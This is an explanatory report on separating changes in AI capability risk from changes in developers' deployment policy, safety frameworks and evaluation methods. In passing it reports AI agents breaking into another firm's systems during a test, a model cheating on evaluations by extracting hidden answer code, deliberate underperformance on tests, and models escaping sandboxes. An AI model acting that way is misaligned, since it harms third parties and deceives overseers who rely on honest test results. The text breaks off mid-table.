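# Telling a change in AI capability risk from a change in deployment policy

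## Capability, risk and the decision to release

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (maker of GPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), decide for each new model who may use it, for what and under which restrictions. They release some models to the public on the day they announce them. They limit others to a short list of vetted customers, keep them inside the company, or withdraw them after release. Companies often justify these restrictions by saying that a model is dangerous, for example because it can find flaws in other people's software or could help someone grow a pathogen. But the decision to release or withhold a model does not by itself show whether the model is safe.

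That reading fails because a company can change its mind about a model that has not changed, and can also sell a much more dangerous model on the same terms as before. Capability risk is the harm a model could add if people could use its full abilities without safeguards. Residual risk is the harm still expected once safeguards and limits on access are in place. Deployment policy is the developer's decisions about who may use the model, for what, and under which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use: training the model to refuse, vetting users, monitoring what they do, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful.

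### From an ability to a loss

Suppose a model can write a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer. Safety engineers would call this ability a hazard, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety engineering to AI, defines as a potential source of harm. The ability alone causes no loss. For a loss to occur, someone who wants to attack must get access to the model and get a request past the safeguards. The model's help must then make the attack more likely to work than it would be with other tools, and the attack must get through the victim's defences and harm the victim.

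Safety standards treat risk as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Testing the model alone doesn't measure either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) attributes major risks to the combination of capability, generality and depth of deployment. For example, the same model poses a different risk in a chat window than it does with access to a web browser and a company's passwords.

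The developer controls the middle of this chain. In a plan from October 2024 that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of control: access rules, with looser safeguards for vetted partners; classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time; slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards; and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks (tricks for getting round the safeguards). The developer can tighten or loosen all four without changing the model's abilities. More generally, according to the change log of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reducing risk does not usually require reducing capability.

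### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Most large developers have set out how they intend to make these decisions in a safety framework, a published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. If a model passes a capability threshold, a level of ability the developer has named in advance, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model rated High can, for instance, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while one rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human guidance. OpenAI's rules require adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and also during development if the model is Critical.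 The public learns about the test results and the reasoning mainly from a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers also revise these rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.3 in May 2026, and in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was redoing its own.

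A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but readers easily mistake it for a statement about risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the frameworks set thresholds only for capabilities, which are the source of risk and not a measure of it. They are right about the thresholds but slightly unfair to the frameworks as a whole. OpenAI also calls for a Safeguards Report that assesses the residual risk of a planned release, and Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy in February, promised regular Risk Reports that consider capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

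It is also not always clear whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that its models had come close to some thresholds and that it could not tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that it was high either. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. This was a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as past a threshold because it cannot rule that out, even though tests have not shown it.

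### A formula for misuse

For harm that people do with a model's help, the chain reduces to a product of four terms:

*added harm = attempts × share of attempts that obtain the model's help × rise in the chance of success × loss per success*

How much help raises an attacker's chance of success depends mainly on the model. This increase is a form of uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The share of attempts that get help depends on the developer's policy, which determines who gets an account and what the safeguards let through. The number of attempts and the damage each success causes depend mostly on the outside world. Attackers who fail to get help may still try and succeed, but the model has added nothing to that harm.

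The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Attempts | Share that obtain help | Rise in chance of success | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, open access | 1,000 | 100% | 2 points | 20 |
| Older model, with safeguards | 1,000 | 5% | 2 points | 1 |
| Stronger model, open access | 1,000 | 100% | 4 points | 40 |
| Stronger model, tighter safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 4 points | 0.4 |

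With the loss per success held constant, capability risk doubled between the two models, from 20 extra successes to 40, while residual risk fell from 1 to 0.4. A company that released the stronger model under the tighter safeguards could truthfully say that the model was the most dangerous it had built and that this release was safer than the last one. When the rise in success doubles, the share that gets through must halve, here from 5% to 2.5%, to keep residual risk constant.

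Capability risk still matters when residual risk is low, because it shows how much harm could result if the safeguards fail. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, extra successes rise from 0.4 to 40 with the stronger model, but only from 1 to 20 with the older one.

The closest published relative of this formula comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They take the number of attempts *a*, the damage per success *D*, and the chance *p(t)* that someone succeeds after investing time *t*. They then average over *f(t)*, the distribution of how much time people are willing to invest. The harm an AI assistant adds is the difference between the world with it and the world without it:

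*U = a × D × ∫ [p_with(t) − p_without(t)] f(t) dt*

(The paper's own equation for the world without an assistant carries the label of the unguarded assistant, evidently a slip, since the text defines the term correctly.)

In this model, safeguards delay users who get round them by however long the evasion takes, but those users end up with the same help. If a project would take 60 days with an unguarded model and evasion takes another 90 (these figures are also invented), the attacker has the same chance of success on day 150 as he would have had on day 60 without safeguards. The value of the safeguards then depends on how many attackers will keep going for 150 days. The simple formula reduces all of this to one share, which makes it easier to use but leaves out that the people who get through are probably the most persistent.

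Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and concede that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems a fair reason to use the model to work out whether risk has risen or fallen, but a poor reason to quote a figure from it.

The terms also don't divide neatly between model, policy and world. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, separates three kinds of uplift in cyberattacks: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, more attacks launched, and larger or better-defended victims within reach. A stronger model can therefore raise the number of attempts and the loss per success, as well as the chance of success. If the stronger model in the table also doubled the attempts and tripled the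 loss per success, 2,000 attempts at 1% and 4 points would give 0.8 successes and a total loss of 2.4, compared with 1 for the older model. Residual risk would rise even though the safeguards were five times as tight.

Changes in the outside world can affect the risk estimate in two other ways. Better defences, such as patched software, can lower both the chance of success and the damage, and Clymer and colleagues would count them under those two terms. The rise in the chance of success is also measured against a baseline, so if a rival releases an equally capable model for free, the first model adds less than it did, even though nobody has altered it. OpenAI avoids a moving baseline in its High threshold for biology by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. This keeps the threshold fixed from one model to the next, but the threshold no longer tracks what the model adds today.

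### Four combinations

Capability risk, deployment policy, both or neither may have changed between two models or between two dates for the same model.

| Capability risk | Deployment policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | A developer finds its new model far better at hacking and offers it only to vetted security firms. |
| Changed | Unchanged | A developer swaps in a much stronger model under the same name, terms and classifiers. |
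| Unchanged | Changed | A developer opens a model to all paying users that only vetted firms could use last month. |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | A developer ships a faster version with the same abilities on the same terms. |

By OpenAI's account, both capability risk and deployment policy changed with its Astra model. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, describes Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and ties its release to stronger safeguards.

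News coverage follows the policy column because policy changes are what gets announced. A stronger model released on unchanged terms is the case most likely to go unnoticed, because there is no policy decision to report. With the table's numbers, its residual risk still doubles from 1 to 2. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has become more capable when only access to it has changed. Removing the older model's safeguards raises residual risk from 1 to 20 without changing the model's capability.

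Sometimes only the developer's knowledge has changed. Three and a half weeks before it placed Astra at Critical, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out that level. Reaching that conclusion did not change what the model could do. Testing may also have missed abilities the model already had, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

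### When the model itself does the harm

The formula assumes a person who wants to cause harm and a model that helps, but a model can also take harmful actions without being asked. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against what it calls misaligned models, which cause the harm autonomously. Vetting customers does not address the risk from a misaligned model. That risk depends on the model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to take harmful actions on its own, as distinct from whether it is able to. Two models with identical scores on a hacking test can differ greatly in how often they hack something without instructions.

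A rough counterpart to the misuse formula would multiply the number of model runs by the chance that the model attempts something harmful in a run, the chance that containment and monitoring fail to stop it, and the resulting loss. To use invented numbers again, a million runs, one harmful attempt per 100,000 runs and safeguards that miss one attempt in ten would give one harmful event on average. Capability affects the chance that safeguards fail, since a more able model is presumably better at escaping a sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which developers test it.

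That calculation doesn't involve customers. The runs can all take place inside the company, during training, testing or everyday work by its own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accordingly treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safety review. OpenAI learned this partly from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another firm's systems during a test. It now holds that frontier models should train without live internet access.

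Outsiders see much less of these earlier stages. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have become more open about public releases in recent years, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal use, even though the most advanced systems are often used internally first. If a company withholds a model from the public but uses it to work on the company's own code, the share of outside attackers who get the model's help falls to almost nothing, unless the model is stolen. The model's propensity to act harmfully stays the same, and the company may be running it a million times a day.

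## Recording what changed

To work out why a developer restricted or released a model, an outsider first has to establish what has changed since last time. Announcements are a poor guide because a company may change the model, the safeguards and the customer list on the same day and explain only one of those changes. A dated record with six entries keeps the changes separate. The outsider fills it in once for the earlier date and once for the later one, writing "unknown" wherever the documents give no answer.

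| Entry | Where a change shows | What usually goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | System card, release notes | Updates under an unchanged name; versions that only staff use |
| Safeguards | System card, risk report | How strict the classifiers are; adjustments between two reports |
| Access | Launch post, terms of use | Who asked and got a refusal; which customers have exemptions |
| Rules and thresholds | Safety framework and its change log | What the old rule would have required for the new model |
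| Tests | System card, outside evaluators' reports | Tests the developer dropped; how hard the testers tried |
| Outside world | Rivals' releases, incident reports, software patches | Most of it, unless the developer relies on it in its own defence |

A lack of information in the documents does not justify writing "unchanged", and a company may delete a goal because it has met it. In October 2026, Anthropic removed a goal from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals, the company met this goal almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September. Someone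 who only compared two copies of the list could think the company had given up. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and the goal's title, "World-class internal red-teaming", is broader than a comparison on biological classifiers. The safeguards entry should record that testing of those classifiers improved, by Anthropic's own account.

The outside-world entry takes the most work. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to analyse competitors' models only if it both judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends its own decision partly on marginal risk, the risk its models add to what others already pose. Otherwise the reader has to look up what competitors had released by the same date.

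### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

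This covers the rules entry and much of the model entry. It covers internal use poorly because developers send their summaries of its risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. Developers also make the first judgement about whether a change is material.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring companies to record their motives. Before placing a model on the European market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company reached its decision. The public sees at most a summary. Because the report covers reasons for going ahead, a developer that keeps a model off the market does not have to give the same account of why it held back.

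SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to check what developers publish, though Illinois's SB 315 addresses audits. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, proposes treating critical AI safety controls the way the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 treats financial controls. The act requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and many public companies must have an independent auditor verify the assessment. Such verification would help most with the safeguards entry, where readers now have little evidence besides the developer's own statements.

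The legal duties may also apply to a different document from the one in the news. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and the new document warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. So a company could presumably rewrite its better-known framework without having to justify the change to California, as long as it left the compliance document unchanged. A reader should record the version of both documents.

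### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, separately from its system cards. They are probably the best source for the safeguards entry, because the company has committed to listing notable cases where its practice departed from the previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on policy changes since the last report and notes on its coverage of unreleased models. Each report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the record should use that date.

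Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge the report's conclusions from it. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has also been able to ask for a review. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will in the meantime "effectively be grading its own homework".

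Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. According to The Korea Times, it gave six external researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic plans to put at least $1 billion over five years into a partnership with Accenture to expand independent assessment, and that Accenture will add $1 billion of its own. Employee-level access could fill gaps that published reports leave in the record. But the funding could leave assessors close to the position Anthropic's policy warns against, in which a reviewer's revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

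### Comparing two versions of a framework

Any summary of a new framework leaves things out, so the comparison should start from the two full texts. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping its old versions, with marked-up comparisons, on its policy page. Its change log is no substitute, because the entry for version 3.0, the largest revision so far, has only two sentences, one calling it a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to a blog post.

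Readers should match thresholds by what they describe rather than by name. For each one, they can note whom the model must help, how much it must help them and compared with what, and how large the potential harm is. They can also note how the safeguards are worded, because a company that writes "we will" makes a firmer commitment than one that writes "we expect to", and a sentence about what "a frontier developer should" do doesn't commit any company to act.

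The most useful check is to assess the same model under both the old and new wording. If it would cross a threshold under the old wording but not the new, a lower rating reflects a change in the rules rather than a safer model, and belongs in the entry for rule changes.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that sentence. Semafor fairly described the change as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause development.

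Beside each threshold, the new text has two columns of safeguards, which list what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that helps people make novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. According to Williams and Freund, the older policy presented some of them as Anthropic's own commitments, with an exception in case competitors did less.

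Anthropic gave three reasons. It could not determine from its tests whether models had passed the thresholds, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone; RAND describes Level 5, the top of its scale, as "currently not possible". Anthropic also said it could have defined the future levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

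Williams and Freund report a further argument that the earlier policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If the argument is right, a statement from before February 2026 that a model fell short of such a threshold deserves somewhat less trust than the same statement made afterwards, when less depended on it.

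Williams and Freund find that the revision did not lower any of Anthropic's existing safeguards. The protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had switched on in May 2025, stayed in place. In the six-entry record, only the entry for the rules changes. The revision did not alter any model, loosen any classifier or admit any new customer, and residual risk was the same the day after the revision as the day before.

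The change concerns what Anthropic will do when a later model passes a threshold. Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to one day deploy a model with unacceptable risks, though they admit they never much expected it to pause. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more favourable, particularly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports add a good deal and help make up for the changes. On balance, they also prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company would not keep.

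Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions, he adds, explicitly allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it could not go back on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

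Karnofsky is right about the text. But a commitment's effect also depends on what people believe about it, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. What the policy allowed and what outsiders understood both belong in the rules entry. The practical lesson for readers today is to look for the exceptions before treating any framework as a prediction of what the company will do.

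### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy twice in April 2026 and again in May and July. The revisions did not all make the policy stricter. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, each removal from a public Risk Report. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

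One change is easy to miss because the change log does not state it directly. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover a model used only inside the company if the model could pose significant risks, under any of the policy's thresholds, beyond those of Anthropic's public models. By version 3.4, this duty applies only to risks from misalignment and automated research, and the model's risks must significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. A Risk Report would no longer have to cover an internal model that was only much better at biology. The closest entry in the change log, for version 3.3, is that Anthropic "refines our approach to off-cycle updates" on individual models.

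The narrower rule makes some sense because outsiders would have to steal an internal model to misuse it. But if a later report contains no biological assessment of an internal model, that is not evidence that Anthropic found nothing.

### When a threshold changes its meaning

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) can no longer be used to track the risk of new models. In 2023 a level referred both to a class of models and to the safeguards they needed. From October 2024 it referred only to safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic has used the term only for safeguards it already maintains, because it decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. The policy therefore no longer has an ASL-4 for a new model to reach, so the lack of an ASL-4 announcement is not evidence that risk is low.

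Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic did not change this definition between versions 3.0 and 3.4. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and its wording changed a great deal in May.

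| CB-2 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model must do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, from design to deployment |
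| Compared with | Nothing stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May wording requires more of the model, which must now replace a rare expert rather than only help, but it sets a lower bar for how harmful the weapon must be. A model that gives an expert team useful but partial help towards something far worse than COVID-19 would meet the February criterion but not the May one. A model that could replace the expert, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, would meet only the May criterion.

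In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, Anthropic noted that a very literal reading of the earlier CB-2 wording would cover many models. This is plausible, because a team of experts can get significant help from almost any capable assistant. Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 at that time therefore depended on how it read its own definition. A reader who compares an April verdict with one from June is comparing judgements made under different definitions, even though both are labelled CB-2.

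The threshold for automated AI research has moved even more. Version 2.2 had two thresholds. A model would meet the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one. By July, the threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observed or expected progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible major cause.

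Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July revision also settled a harder case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its usual speed, and that the tools double it, keeping the overall pace unchanged. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold is not met, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady overall pace could well continue as it is. This argument is sensible, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research while remaining below the threshold.

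The new wording made a difference four months later, on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share sale that it had crossed this threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and the overall pace of its work, not on anything it had seen in its current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) says both statements can be true. The July text supports him because it counts acceleration that the company only expects. Under the February text, Anthropic would have had to decide whether a model could do the compressing.

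So the November announcement is a forecast, and the record should show it as one, noting that the threshold was met without a change in any model. The practical effects are less clear. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes outside review of its Risk Reports, but its binding minimum for such reviews applies to reports on a model that has itself crossed the threshold, and Anthropic does not believe that Mythos 5.2 has.

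A name can also change while the substance stays the same. Version 3.4 uses "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" for what version 3.0 called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", and the definition is almost word for word the same. Some dangers have no threshold. Williams and Freund observe that version 3.0 removed nuclear and radiological risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old policy had only listed as under assessment. If Anthropic restricts a model because of its hacking ability, the reader will not find a corresponding threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

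### OpenAI's categories and levels

OpenAI made a similar break in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models on persuasion, among other risks, using four levels from Low to Critical. The second version removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (its published guidelines for model behavior), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The three categories the framework still tracks are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

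Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already risen to "medium" on persuasion when the company stopped rating it. Later models should be recorded as "no longer rated" on persuasion, since they could be far more persuasive than earlier models. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks into a new group of research categories, along with abilities such as deliberately underperforming in tests. It is still working out how to measure the categories in this group.

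The company also removed the Low and Medium levels, so an unrated model may be almost harmless or just short of High. Risk can rise steadily across a series of unrated models without the ratings showing it.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously promised not to release a model above medium risk, would now release one rated high if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The two ratings measure different things, so the relaxation may be smaller than it sounds. The first framework scored each model before and after safeguards, and its Medium limit applied to the score after them, which this report calls residual risk. The new High rating describes capability, so a model with High capability and good safeguards might well have scored Medium under the old framework and been released.

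The old rule at least stated how much risk could remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, finds the new one clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it also makes what seems the better criticism, that the new version's sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance and so commit the company to little.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*, links the rewrite to the breach of Hugging Face and to OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI appears not to have published the new framework by mid-November. When it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, it still linked to its page on the April 2025 version. CNA's *OpenAI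 says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October, but that is a separate document about how models should behave.

Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell yet whether the rewrite will move a threshold, add a category or change what a rating requires. Some practices changed before the rewrite was finished. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. The monitoring belongs under safeguards whatever the final text contains.

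OpenAI published its definition of Critical more than sixteen months before applying it to Astra, so the higher rating did not come from a change in the definition. The company may still have changed how it interprets that definition, and only the test results can show whether it did.

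## Testing whether the model became more capable

A test score depends on both the model and the test conditions. If a new model gets better tools, more computing time or more lenient marking than the old one, it can score higher even if the two are equally capable. A fair comparison tests both models under the same conditions.

| Precaution | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Use the same tasks | A new set that happens to be easier or to suit one model |
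| Give both models the same tools and surrounding software | Crediting the model with a gain that came from the software |
| Allow the same computing budget | Mistaking a model that ran out of time for one that lacks the ability |
| Score both in the same way | Marking a shortcut as a failure for one model and a success for the other |
| Test helpful-only versions | Counting a refusal as an inability |
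| Rerun the older model | Setting a new score beside one from a test that has since changed |
| Repeat the runs and report an interval | Taking luck for a difference |

Refusals cause the crudest errors. In an invented example, an older model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and never refuses. Its successor could solve 60% but refuses every second task, so it scores only 30% although its ability rose by half. Testing a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse, avoids this problem. When METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a "railfree" version as well as the final one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains both kinds of result. Its figures come from the final model with safeguards unless otherwise noted, so readers have to check which version each figure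 describes.

A model's name isn't enough to identify it. In spring 2026, some people argued that Mythos Preview was not notably better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, traces part of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos Preview: an early internal one, which was close to GPT-5.5, and a much stronger one from April that Anthropic gave to its partners.

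### Equal budgets and full effort

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, is harder to keep the same across tests than the list of tasks. A large part of it is how long testers let the model work, which they usually limit by the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) the model reads and writes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. The gains varied widely between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that already had a generous limit, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. All ten models that attempted a set of hacking tasks were still improving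 when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to measure the most they could do.

Newer models also tend to make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. A small budget can therefore make two generations look closer in capability than they are, even if both get the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at equal budgets over a wide range, which shows where their performance diverges.

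The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of short hacking exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time. AISI accepts that this understates what the models can do, because without the limit the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate the trend it follows. A capped score is decent evidence that one model beats another, but poor evidence of what an attacker who uses more tokens could do with either.

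The kind of gain the testers found also matters. McFadyen and colleagues separate reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is how many tasks a model can solve at all, and they count a task if the model solves it in at least two independent runs. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens a solution takes. With newer models, reach grew on all six benchmarks in that analysis, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. An attacker who can retry without penalty gains most from reach, since one success is enough. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt would alert the victim.

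### When the score moves and the model does not

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, both published on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

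The older model would have gained from such changes too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. But the comparison that spread in September was between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the two numbers side by side without that caveat. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol, but one of 55 points instead of 92.

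Both harnesses are valid, but for different purposes. To find out whether Astra improved on Sol, the reader needs results for both models from the same harness, and ARC Prize designed the standard one for such comparisons. The adapter probably gives a better estimate of what a user could achieve with Astra, because OpenAI offers the same features to its paying developers.

Statistical choices can move a score as well. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length means how long a person would need. It fits this curve to the results:

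*chance of success = σ(β × [log h − log t])*

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling assumptions that correcting the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models had not changed. The correction might, for example, have lowered a model's horizon from 10 hours to 8. Anyone who then compared a new model's 10 hours with the old model's uncorrected 10 would miss a 25% gain.

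In an odder example from the same post, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when its results were changed to show it solving every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The horizon fell because the curve no longer had to bend to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the public tasks lowered it to about 7 hours. METR finds that most reasonable choices stay inside its published intervals, but those are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. The long tasks are a particular weakness, because when METR enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In METR (2026), one of the method's main developers complained that many people overstate the method's precision.

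Scoring made the largest difference of all with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
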